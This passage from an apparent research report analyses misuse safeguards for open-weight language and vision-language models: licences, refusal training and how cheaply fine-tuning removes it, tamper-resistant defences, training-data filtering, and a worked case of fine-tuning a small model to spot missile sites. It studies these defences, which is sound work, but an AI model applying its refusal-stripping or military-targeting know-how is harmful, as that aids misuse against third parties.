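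Under the recital, whether safeguards are adequate depends partly on whether people could foreseeably get around them "without significant technical modification". This comes close to making effort a legal test, since a provider has to plan for misuse that takes little work but may not have to plan for misuse that takes a lot. The recital doesn't define "significant". Rao's fine-tuning runs did modify a model, but they were so quick and cheap that a provider would struggle to argue that the modification was significant.

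### Whom restrictions deter

Restrictions can still be useful. McDuff and colleagues argue that they deter even without aggressive enforcement, because companies employ lawyers to ensure compliance with the licences they accept. Klyman likewise expects most private-sector users to obey, since a breach carries legal risk, and adds that most people have no interest in the forbidden uses anyway. Both argue from incentives, and neither measures how many forbidden projects a licence has stopped. Klyman also suggests that developers who want many commercial users may leave restrictions out, for fear that cautious lawyers would steer their clients to another model, which lends the argument some indirect support.

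The incentive can be large. Roughly,

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance that enforcement succeeds × loss

A company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion would face a maximum fine of €140 million for a practice banned under Article 5. If the company thinks it has a 1% chance of having to pay that, its expected penalty is €1.4 million, about thirty times the $47,200 cost of the invented project in the previous section. Such a company could easily afford the work but might well give up because of the law. An anonymous person whom no authority can find has an expected penalty of about zero, so the work is their only obstacle.

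A licence claim needs a defendant that the claimants can identify and that has the money to pay. Anthropic was such a defendant when it settled a claim over pirated books in its training data for $1.5 billion, as Jewitt and colleagues recount in *Don't Trust the Label*, although that case was about copying books and not about a forbidden use of a model. Public bodies are similarly exposed. A police force, for example, has a budget to defend and must answer to courts, and evidence from a system it had no right to use could embarrass it in both settings.

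A developer can strengthen this effect by giving companies a reason to get in touch. Ultralytics' *Responsible Use Policy* covers a family of open vision models with more than 250 million downloads. The models are free to use under a licence that requires anyone who distributes software built on them to publish its source code. Companies that want to keep their code private must buy a commercial licence, and Ultralytics then records their intended use and screens them. The policy forbids repressive surveillance for all users, while military projects and large-scale surveillance systems need approval before Ultralytics will sign a contract.

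For people who use the free version, Ultralytics relies on the open-source licence and its terms of service. These give much weaker protection, partly because Ultralytics doesn't know who the users are. Chae and colleagues also point out that recognised open-source licences, including the family this one belongs to, can't restrict the field of use. Ultralytics can refuse to sell a licence for a surveillance project, but the same customer could download the free model and start work immediately.

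Restrictions also deter some researchers whom a developer would rather encourage. Klyman notes that they can discourage researchers from attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and cites a finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. Unless the licence allows testing on prohibited tasks, a careful university may not run the tests, and the first people to learn how well the model performs those tasks may be those who never intended to obey the licence.

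## Removing refusals from a model whose weights are public

Unlike a licence, refusal training changes the model itself, so that it declines forbidden tasks. This works fairly well on a company's own servers, where users can only send requests. Once the weights are public, users can also train the model to stop refusing.

### Why the ability survives

Refusal training is ordinary fine-tuning in which the right answer to certain requests is a refusal. Suppose a model starts to answer a harmful question with a probability of 0.95 before this training and 0.01 after it. The loss falls as a refusal becomes more likely, but it doesn't measure whether the model has forgotten anything. Most of what the model learned earlier about the subject is still in the weights, and training has only changed when it appears in the model's answers.

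Removing refusals takes little work, because the user only has to make an answer likely again, not teach the model the subject. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe refusals as trivial to remove with slight changes to the weights. Separate filters that screen requests or answers offer even less protection, since anyone who runs the model can leave them off.

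The computing needed to remove refusals is cheap. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a model that resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Larger models cost more, but perhaps not much more. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports an experiment by Yong and colleagues on Kimi K2.5, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in which about $500 of fine-tuning cut refusals on a standard set of harmful requests from 100% to 5%. If that figure is right, the cost barrier that Tse and colleagues saw around the largest open models does very little to protect refusals.

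### What TamperBench measured

Removing a model's refusals may also make it much less useful, because careless training can damage its other abilities. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both safety and usefulness in *TAMPERBENCH*. They tampered with 21 open language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in nine ways each. Two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, to represent users with no bad intentions, and the other seven were deliberate attacks. For each combination of model and method, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result in which the model's score on a general exam fell by no more than 10%.

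An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. Those with seven or eight billion parameters and no added defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller trials on two larger models, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B reached 0.93, so larger models don't seem to resist tampering any better.

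These results are more worrying than a bare count of refusals because the attacked models had to remain useful. When Hossain and colleagues dropped that condition, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut its exam score from 59% to 18%. The resulting model's answers looked very harmful, but it might not have been much help to anyone.

Harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score was 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after deliberate attacks. Someone who adapts an open model to inspect welds could therefore unknowingly make it more likely to answer harmful questions.

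Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences against tampering. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven such defences to each of three models. None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. On the two chat models, four of the seven left the average score after deliberate attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's score.

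TamperBench covers only text models, and its grader can give high scores to answers that are convincing but wrong. The results are therefore strong evidence that refusals are easy to remove and that general ability remains afterwards, but weaker evidence about how much a tampered model would actually help someone, which depends on what it learned before the tampering.

### What adding vision does to refusals

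A VLM that answers questions often inherits its refusals from the language model inside it. Training that language model to work with images can weaken them. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues found this in several early VLMs in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024). On one set of unsafe questions without images, the Vicuna language model failed to refuse 9.5%, while LLaVA-1.5, which is built on Vicuna, failed to refuse 26.5%. Retraining LLaVA without the 247 training examples that a classifier had flagged as harmful only lowered the figure to 22.5%.

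In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) filtered the training data more thoroughly, removing any example whose text or image a classifier judged unsafe. They then used the remaining data to add vision to Llama 2 Chat, a language model with extensive refusal training. The share of harmful responses on text-only tests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. On tests with images it was 96.2%, but Llama 2 Chat can't take images, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. The model did about as well as before on general language tasks.

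Some of the lost refusals were unnecessary. Llama 2 Chat refused 68% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), while the VLM refused 19.6%. But the VLM also gave five times as many harmful answers, so it had lost warranted refusals too.

Lee and colleagues looked for the cause of the lost refusals in a group of layers that earlier research had linked to refusing. These layers changed considerably while the model learned to use images. Keeping them fixed during that training preserved more refusals on text but helped only modestly with images. The original refusal training had probably taught the model to recognise harmful text, which is of limited use when the harmful part of a request is in the picture.

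A short round of training can repair the damage to a model's refusals. Zong and colleagues assembled VLGuard, a training set of 2,000 images with about 3,000 pairs of instructions and suitable answers, including refusals. They mixed in 5,000 ordinary examples and trained LLaVA-1.5 for less than an hour on two graphics processors. The model went from answering 87.5% of harmful requests about harmless images to answering 0.9%. Safety examples without images lowered the figure only to 85.1%.

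Lee and colleagues saw worse side effects when they trained their own VLM on VLGuard. Harmful responses fell to 0.7% both with and without images, but the model refused 73.2% of the harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Its average on three tests of image understanding also fell from 64.3 to 42.3. Nearly all of that drop came from one test, where its score fell from 61.2 to 2.0, so the model had probably not lost its general ability to understand images. Lee and colleagues appear to have left out the ordinary examples that Zong and colleagues mixed in, which may explain much of the difference. When Zong and colleagues left them out, LLaVA also became overcautious. Lee and colleagues got a better balance by averaging the weights of the cautious model with those of a more talkative one.

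An hour of training can install refusals, which is good for developers. But this also suggests that refusals are a small change to the model, and anyone with the weights can make a small change in the opposite direction.

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. More recent models refuse more often, but unevenly. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares unsafe requests that ask a question about a picture with unsafe requests that ask the model to point out where something is in it. On three sets of requests, models refused between 45.7% and 88.8% of the questions but only between 4.9% and 15% of the pointing requests. This gap matters for surveillance, which often involves finding a particular person or vehicle in an image. Additional safety training raised the refusal rate for pointing requests to above 90% on the two sets it covered and to 68.9% on the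 third.

### When the forbidden task is itself the training

Somebody who fine-tunes a VLM for a harmful use may not need to remove its refusals separately. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained a small version of Gemma 3 on about 1,500 examples. Each paired a photograph of a face with a leading question and a racist answer, for instance that a teenager must belong to a gang. They then asked the model ordinary questions, some about everyday photographs and some without images. Another AI model graded three answers to each question from 0 (harmless) to 100, and they used the worst of the three.

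The average score rose from 1.37 to 70.71 on questions with images, but reached only 41.19 on questions without them. The version with the smallest LoRA addition showed the starkest difference, scoring 39.12 with images and 1.19 without, so a developer who tested it with text alone would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

Gulati and Raval also report that a training set with only 10% harmful examples raised the score to 39.12. The smallest LoRA version, which they trained on harmful examples alone, has the same score and the same margin of error. One of the two figures may therefore be a mistake, and the 10% result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

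Repair only partly worked. Training on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject lowered the score from 70.71 to 40.79. Adjusting the model's internal state while it ran, without changing the weights, lowered it to 50.36 at best. Zong and colleagues had much better results with VLGuard, but they were repairing a side effect of useful training. Gulati and Raval were trying to undo deliberate training on harmful answers, without using any knowledge of what that training contained.

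The experiment used one model and an AI grader, and it measured harmful answers, not refusals or skill at a forbidden task. Still, given its results, a model's good behaviour is unlikely to survive training for something like judging strangers by their faces. That training would probably remove the refusals without any extra work.

### Does the model refuse at all?

Many specialised VLMs may have no relevant refusals to remove. A matching model such as CLIP can't refuse, because it only calculates how similar an image and a caption are. It scores a photograph against "a person at a protest" in the same way as against "a dog".

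A model that writes answers can refuse requests only if someone trained it to or if it kept that behaviour from the language model inside it. Zong and colleagues tested ten VLMs current in early 2024, and all of them answered a large share of unsafe requests. One of the ten was InstructBLIP, which Cavasin and colleagues later tested on crime footage.

Specialising a model doesn't reliably preserve its refusals. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical language models with the general models they were built from. Medical training made the UltraMedical models safer but made Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe less safe, and for MedGemma the effect depended on the model's size. Where safety fell, the likely reason is that training on medical questions rewards a model for always giving an answer.

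A model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb may still not refuse the uses its developer forbids, because many of those uses consist of requests that look innocent. A shop owner might ask "How many cars are parked outside this building?" for an ordinary reason, and someone watching a mosque might ask the same thing. When the picture and the words are identical, training can't teach the model to refuse one person and answer the other. A developer could make the model refuse all such questions, but it would then be of little use for counting cars.

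To find out what protects a specialised VLM from misuse, testers should give it prohibited requests with suitable images and sort the responses. If the model answers correctly, only the licence and the law protect against misuse. If it tries but answers incorrectly, misuse would take further data and training, and that effort may be a deterrent. A refusal doesn't show whether the model can do the task, so the developer has to remove the refusals in-house and test again, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss.

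Few developers publish tests of what their open models can do once the safeguards are removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that developers assess this thoroughly. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

### Attempts to make safeguards last

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The best-known early attempt is TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced. The developer repeatedly simulates an attack during training, sees how the safeguard holds up, and adjusts the original weights so that the same kind of attack works less well next time. In simplified form, training looks for weights θ that minimise

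a × average of L_safe(attack(θ)) + b × L_general(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack. L_safe is high if the attack has defeated the safeguard, and L_general is high if the model has lost its ordinary abilities. By choosing a and b, the developer decides how much usefulness to give up for resistance to attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues first used TAR to suppress weapons-related knowledge. They attacked the finished model with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, mostly 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, on biosecurity and on other subjects. LLMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge from a model, did best among the alternatives after the attacks.

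| Version of Llama-3-8B | Other subjects, before attacks | Biosecurity, before attacks | Biosecurity, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

LLMU's protection mostly failed under the attacks. TAR's mostly held, but TAR lowered the model's score on other subjects by 12.6 points. TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. The TAR model also scored lower on a conversation test, at 6.3 compared with 8.1.

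Outside tests have been less favourable. Qi and colleagues examined several durable safeguards, cautioned against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state, and advised researchers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined kinds of attack. Hossain and colleagues tested the TAR model that its makers had published and found that TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any tampering, the TAR model's exam score was 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. When they applied TAR themselves, it lowered the average harmfulness score after deliberate attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on two others.

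This gap between inventors' results and outside tests is common. Casper and colleagues observe that papers introducing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, whereas outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred training steps at most. Resistance to fine-tuning may not be enough. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that someone who runs a model on their own computer may be able to get round its safeguards without changing the weights.

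Defences may work better against weak or accidental tampering. When Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened attack, it cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the attack produced scores of at least 0.82 against every defence they tuned. A defence like this could help a hospital that wants its fine-tuned model to keep refusing, but it would hardly slow someone determined to remove the refusals.

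Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of attacks, for longer, and perhaps starting during the model's original training. They also recommend releasing models in stages, so that developers can see how people use a model before giving up control of it. But they aren't sure whether tamper resistance can ever become a meaningful barrier to misuse, or whether the need to obtain training data would hold attackers back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for work on tamper-resistant forgetting, tests under realistic misuse, and filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

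Most defences protect refusals or suppress something the model already knows. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) examines whether a developer can stop a released model from acquiring a chosen ability through later training while leaving it useful for everything else, which is closer to what the developer of a specialised VLM would need. If that worked for VLMs, a developer could publish a satellite-image model that resisted learning to find military sites. The method is for language models, though, and it may prove much weaker in other people's tests than in its inventors', as TAR did.

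## When the ability was left out of the training data

Refusals are easy to remove because the ability behind them is still in the weights. A developer can instead leave the relevant material out of the training data so the model never learns the ability. Anyone who wants the ability then has to train the model to acquire it, and the argument from effort relies on that work.

This method, data filtering, gives the argument its best support. Filtered language models have withstood far more fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after training. But the protection comes mostly from the cost of obtaining the missing data, and it works best for specialist knowledge that a model can't piece together from everything else it learned. Filtering is less effective for many visual skills because a model can piece them together from its other training data.

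### Models that never read about bioweapons

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the whole collection and the others on versions without biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

Such collections hold hundreds of millions of documents, too many to check one by one with a large model, so the team built a two-stage filter that took less than 1% as much computing as training the model. First, a program searched each document for terms such as "pathogen", using a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents in WMDP, a research collection of documents and test questions on subjects relevant to weapons. The program kept every document with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total. A small classifier,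 trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then judged the rest.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything that the word list caught. That was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage, which used more specialist text. A milder version used the classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage and removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents. The classifier cleared almost half of what the word list had flagged, so the strict filter probably removed a lot of harmless biology text. Even so, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

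The team tested the models for weapons-related knowledge using WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, but always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In another version of the test, it scored each possible answer separately so that the model couldn't compare them, and the filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

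### Trying to teach the missing knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models for two passes through the WMDP biology documents, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This was more fine-tuning than in any of the earlier studies they compared. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best post-training defences.

The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, which trains an ordinary model so that forbidden subjects disrupt its internal processing. The team also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models knew no more about the forbidden subject than before. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model for unrelated work is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

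Models trained on filtered data can still use information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract that contained the answer, both filtered and unfiltered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no defence stopped an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt. The weakness may matter less than it seems because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can look up the relevant documents could also read them without a model.

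Later work suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to cutting the compute to about a thirtieth.

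They worked at this level of detail because models can learn from small fragments of text. They give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, so a developer can combine filtering with refusal training.

### What the computing and the data cost

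O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours. That comes to $170 at $5 per processor-hour, the price assumed in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). But O'Brien and colleagues made four attempts, and Maiwald and colleagues interpret the 17 hours as the total for all four. A single attempt would then take about ten processor-hours and cost $50.

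A rough calculation supports the lower figure. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one attempt needs

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an H100, a processor of similar speed, performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. One attempt would therefore take ten or eleven hours. At the same rate, training the original model took about 19,000 hours, or $76,000 at their price of $4 an hour. The adversary's computing for one attempt would cost about 1,800 times less than the developer's.

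Computing on this scale is hardly an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be the bottleneck, because finding and selecting it takes expert knowledge. WMDP's makers reported spending over $200,000, but that covers all its datasets and test questions, not only the biology text.

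| Cost of restoring the missing knowledge | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing, if one attempt takes 10 processor-hours | $50 |
| Computing, if one attempt takes 34 processor-hours | $170 |
| Training data, as O'Brien and colleagues estimate it | Potentially tens of thousands of dollars |
| All WMDP datasets and tests, for comparison | Over $200,000 |

Even if the data cost only $20,000, that would be more than a hundred times the cost of the computing. Dangerous material might cost more, since WMDP is a fairly harmless substitute that researchers built for experiments. But O'Brien and colleagues say nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset affects the results of training on it. A careless collection might work nearly as well as a careful one, in which case the estimate is far too high.

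The estimate also assumes that the adversary has to assemble the data. WMDP's makers already have a set of biology documents, which they share with researchers who apply for access. Someone who obtained a copy would need only the computing and the skill to use it. The protection therefore depends partly on who holds such datasets. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but withheld the text their filter caught, which would have been a convenient training set for an adversary.

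### A specialised model whose missing data are public

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, for which the data cost almost nothing. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Like specialised VLMs, they are often small and open.

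The team trained versions of a popular protein model, ESM-2, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on all the available proteins and others on collections without viral proteins. The strictest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins, for a total of 4.8% of the entries. Filtering made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and hardly changed their results on other proteins.

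The filtered models recovered almost completely when the team fine-tuned them on the missing proteins. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost $47 to $79. The team didn't count the cost of finding the sequences, which is reasonable because most are in public databases.

Recovering the ability took more resources in larger models, so filtering could become a serious obstacle for models much bigger than these. This offers little reassurance to the developer of a specialised VLM with a few billion parameters, which is about the size of the largest protein model tested.

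Permitted data also helped more than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model to predict mutations in non-viral proteins, its accuracy on viral ones also improved, closing 63% of the original gap. It was still less accurate than an unfiltered model given the same training. Permitted data probably helped more here because learning to predict mutations in one protein helps a model predict them in another, whereas training on Wikipedia does little to help it answer specialist biology questions. Fine-tuning a specialised VLM on a permitted task could likewise restore part of a closely related ability that the developer had filtered out.

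### What OpenAI's team got out of gpt-oss

In OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary who could afford both the data and the computing. The fine-tuned model mostly did worse than o3 on OpenAI's biology tests, but it roughly matched o3 on average across four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. They also compared it with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three leading open models of mid-2025. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, by small margins on most tests. This comparison favoured gpt-oss because the team hadn't fine-tuned the other models in the same way.

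OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data. It screened out hazardous biosecurity material and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of the halving by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI hadn't halved. After being trained to stop refusing, the two models did about equally well on biology. This result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter was meant to remove all the relevant material, because gpt-oss could still learn from the half that remained. Casper and colleagues conclude from such mixed results that the effect of filtering may depend on the details of how a developer does it.

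Fine-tuning improved some abilities much more than others. The model went from refusing nearly all written questions about biological threats to outscoring human experts on them. It still scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had used o3 to create exercises for that skill.

Even with OpenAI's resources, further training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. The team used 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, but the model's score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the team gave it hints. There were no refusals to remove, and most failures came from weaknesses in general skills, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

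Fine-tuning could not easily supply the general competence that the task required, so effort was a barrier here, though it didn't protect anyone for long. This is less reassuring for VLMs, which usually have that competence already, as Rao's factory-inspection model did.

### The hacking skills that Moonshot couldn't filter out

In October 2026, 14 months after OpenAI's study, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody was training it to hack. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks among its training exercises. It removed both before releasing the weights but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

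*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot tested the released model on real software flaws. The model exploited 81% of them, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material left in and 33.3% for the previous model, K3. Removing the material therefore reduced the improvement over K3 by 9.5 points out of 57.2, or about a sixth.

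One likely reason for this small effect is that the filtering came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with further training, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. Another is that hacking relies largely on ordinary programming skills. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as fixing one, and Moonshot wanted its model to be good at fixing flaws. Casper and colleagues had named hacking as a case where filtering might work poorly, because the harmful ability is closely tied to a useful one.

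The removal served Moonshot's stated aim of not pushing the limits of what open models can do. The released model scored below DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which reached 85.7%, while the unfiltered version would have beaten it. But an adversary who wants a capable hacking model has little need to restore the missing 9.5 points.

### Does filtering work on images?

There is little evidence on images. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts images as well as text, but the hacking test was about code. O'Brien and colleagues also worked only with text, and Casper and colleagues list extending filtering to other kinds of data as an open problem.

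O'Brien and colleagues noticed that earlier attempts to filter out toxic text hadn't reliably made models safer. They suspect that filtering can suppress precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not general tendencies that a model can exhibit without such knowledge. This distinction could help predict which visual skills filtering will suppress. Recognising a rare skin disease takes specialist knowledge, but noticing that a person has entered a building takes abilities that a model could learn from millions of ordinary photographs.

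*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) studies why VLMs fail, not how to prevent misuse, but it includes an experiment that filtered images. Before training a LLaVA model to connect pictures with words, the researchers removed examples of chosen objects, such as zebras. They dropped an example if its text named the object or if CLIP rated the picture as likely to show it. This removed at most 9% of the data. After training, the language model inside LLaVA still answered the question "What is a zebra?" correctly.

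The result isn't surprising, because the language model had learned about zebras before it became part of a VLM. Most developers of specialised VLMs also build on parts someone else trained, so filtering their own data affects only what they add. To do for images what *Deep Ignorance* did for text, a developer would have to train the encoder from scratch on filtered images, and probably the language model on filtered text. The developer would then lose most of the savings that make specialised VLMs affordable.

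A model might need little help to recover an ability that was left out of its training data. The LLaVA researchers also asked their model "What is a horse-like animal with black and white stripes?", which describes a zebra in terms of more common things. A model that has never seen a zebra has still seen horses and stripes. Its encoder probably already represents both, so a few labelled images of zebras could be enough to teach it the combination. Similarly, the simple classifier that Radford and colleagues trained to sort faces by race made better use of CLIP's existing visual features without adding new ones.

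Specialist facts are different because learning one may not help a model learn the next. Even a model with broad knowledge of chemistry can't predict the result of a particular experiment from the names of the chemicals. Someone teaching a model a thousand unrelated facts has to supply all thousand. This may help explain why Rao could use 24 images to teach a model to sort weld defects, while O'Brien and colleagues trained on 24,453 documents and still had difficulty. The two experiments used different tests and aimed at different levels of ability, so the numbers show only a broad contrast.

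Protein models seem to lie between these extremes. They needed examples from the relevant virus families to predict viral sequences well, but they regained part of their ability to predict mutations through training on other proteins. Filtering training data may therefore slow repurposing for some visual tasks and barely affect it for others, even within one domain.

Labelling can still be an obstacle for a visual task, whether or not the developer filtered the training data. If only a few specialists can tell two types of tumour or vehicle apart, and nobody has published their labels, labelling could cost far more than computing, as O'Brien and colleagues expect for dangerous biology.

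Filtering images well is also harder than filtering text. A list of forbidden words misses a photograph whose caption leaves out the important object. The LLaVA researchers checked the pictures as well as the text because they worried about zebras captioned as giraffes. They had to set CLIP's confidence threshold for removing a picture by hand, and they warned that other traces of the objects might have slipped through. If image models learn from small amounts of leftover data as readily as GPT-2 learned French, small objects in the background could undo much of the filtering.

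Filtering might work better if it removed a whole kind of image instead of one kind of object. Casper and colleagues judge that filtering text has worked best when developers removed an entire scientific or technical field, and less well when they removed a narrow topic. Radar images, for example, look very different from photographs, so a model trained without them would have fewer suitable features to build on. A developer whose model needs only ordinary photographs could leave radar out with little loss to its users. The developer of a satellite-image model could not do this as easily, because the images that show farms, roads and ports may also show military bases.

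## A worked case: teaching a small model to find missile sites

Someone who wants a small VLM to find military bases in satellite images will probably have to train it. Köksal and Alatan (2025), at Middle East Technical University in Ankara, trained one to find surface-to-air missile sites. Their paper, *MilChat*, gives enough figures to show where much of the effort went. They later renamed the model SAMChat.

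The adaptation doesn't appear to have broken any rule set by the developer of the base model, Qwen2-VL-2B, a general-purpose VLM with two billion parameters. Qwen (2024), an Alibaba team, released the model under Apache 2.0, and the model's download page shows the same licence. Apache 2.0 allows military work, so this case shows how much effort the adaptation took but isn't an example of a breach.

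### What the project used

The training set contained 301 satellite images, 101 of missile sites and 200 of civilian areas. The missile sites' locations were already public. The table sorts the inputs by component of effort.

| Component | What Köksal and Alatan used | What they don't report |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 301 training images | Hours, fees |
| Labelling | One expert to check the military images; two larger models (Qwen2-VL-72B and GPT-4o) to write captions | Hours, fees |
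| Computing | Four H100 processors for fine-tuning, eight A100s for reinforcement learning | Running time |
| Skilled time | Two researchers | Hours |
| Testing | 303 images (203 military, 100 civilian) | Hours |
| Deployment | None | |

The computing probably cost little. Köksal and Alatan used publicly funded supercomputers in Spain and Turkey. Running the 12 processors in both clusters for a full day would have cost $1,152 at $4 per processor-hour, the price that Maiwald and colleagues assumed for an H100. The clusters may also have been larger than necessary. Köksal and Alatan changed every weight in their model, whereas Rao used LoRA to adapt a larger Qwen model on a single processor.

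Labelling may also have taken little time or training, because a missile site often has a distinctive layout from above. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) gave four beginners a one-hour briefing and then a list of 2,079 places to check. The beginners took 42 minutes on average, or a little over a second per place, and about 95% of the places they accepted were real sites. Other targets, such as rare tumours, would take most people more than an hour to learn to label.

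The remaining requirement, skilled time, was probably the largest. Köksal and Alatan had to design the dataset and compare several ways of training. Copying their best version would take less time, but they give no figures for estimating how much less.

### How much the training helped

Köksal and Alatan tested each version of the model with a prompt that asked it to explain an image in detail but did not mention missiles. They counted an image as flagged if the answer contained the word "military", "missile" or "silo". Recall is the share of the 203 military images that a version flagged.

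They tried two additions to simple fine-tuning. The first was training on reasoning captions, which describe the visible features before drawing a conclusion. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and the training program rewards the better ones. In this case, the better answers were those that used a military word only when the image showed a missile site.

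| Version of Qwen2-VL-2B | Military images flagged (of 203) | Recall | False alarms (of 100 civilian images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39 | 19.2% | 1 |
| Simple fine-tuning | 97 | 47.8% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning captions | 148 | 72.9% | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 158 | 77.8% | 4 |
| Reasoning captions, then reinforcement learning | 164 | 80.8% | 2 |

The version trained by reinforcement learning alone is the best guide to how much effort the training takes. It used no captions, only labels showing which images were military, and it flagged six fewer sites than the best version. In a test of this size, that gap could be chance. The captions may therefore have helped only a little, and 301 labelled images were nearly all that the training required.

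The model can't have achieved most of this gain by memorising places, because 188 of the military test images came from locations outside the training set. But Köksal and Alatan gathered 318 military images of only 129 sites, so some sites must appear in the test several times, which makes the test effectively smaller than its image count suggests. Their counts are also slightly inconsistent, since the training and test sets together contain only 304 military images.

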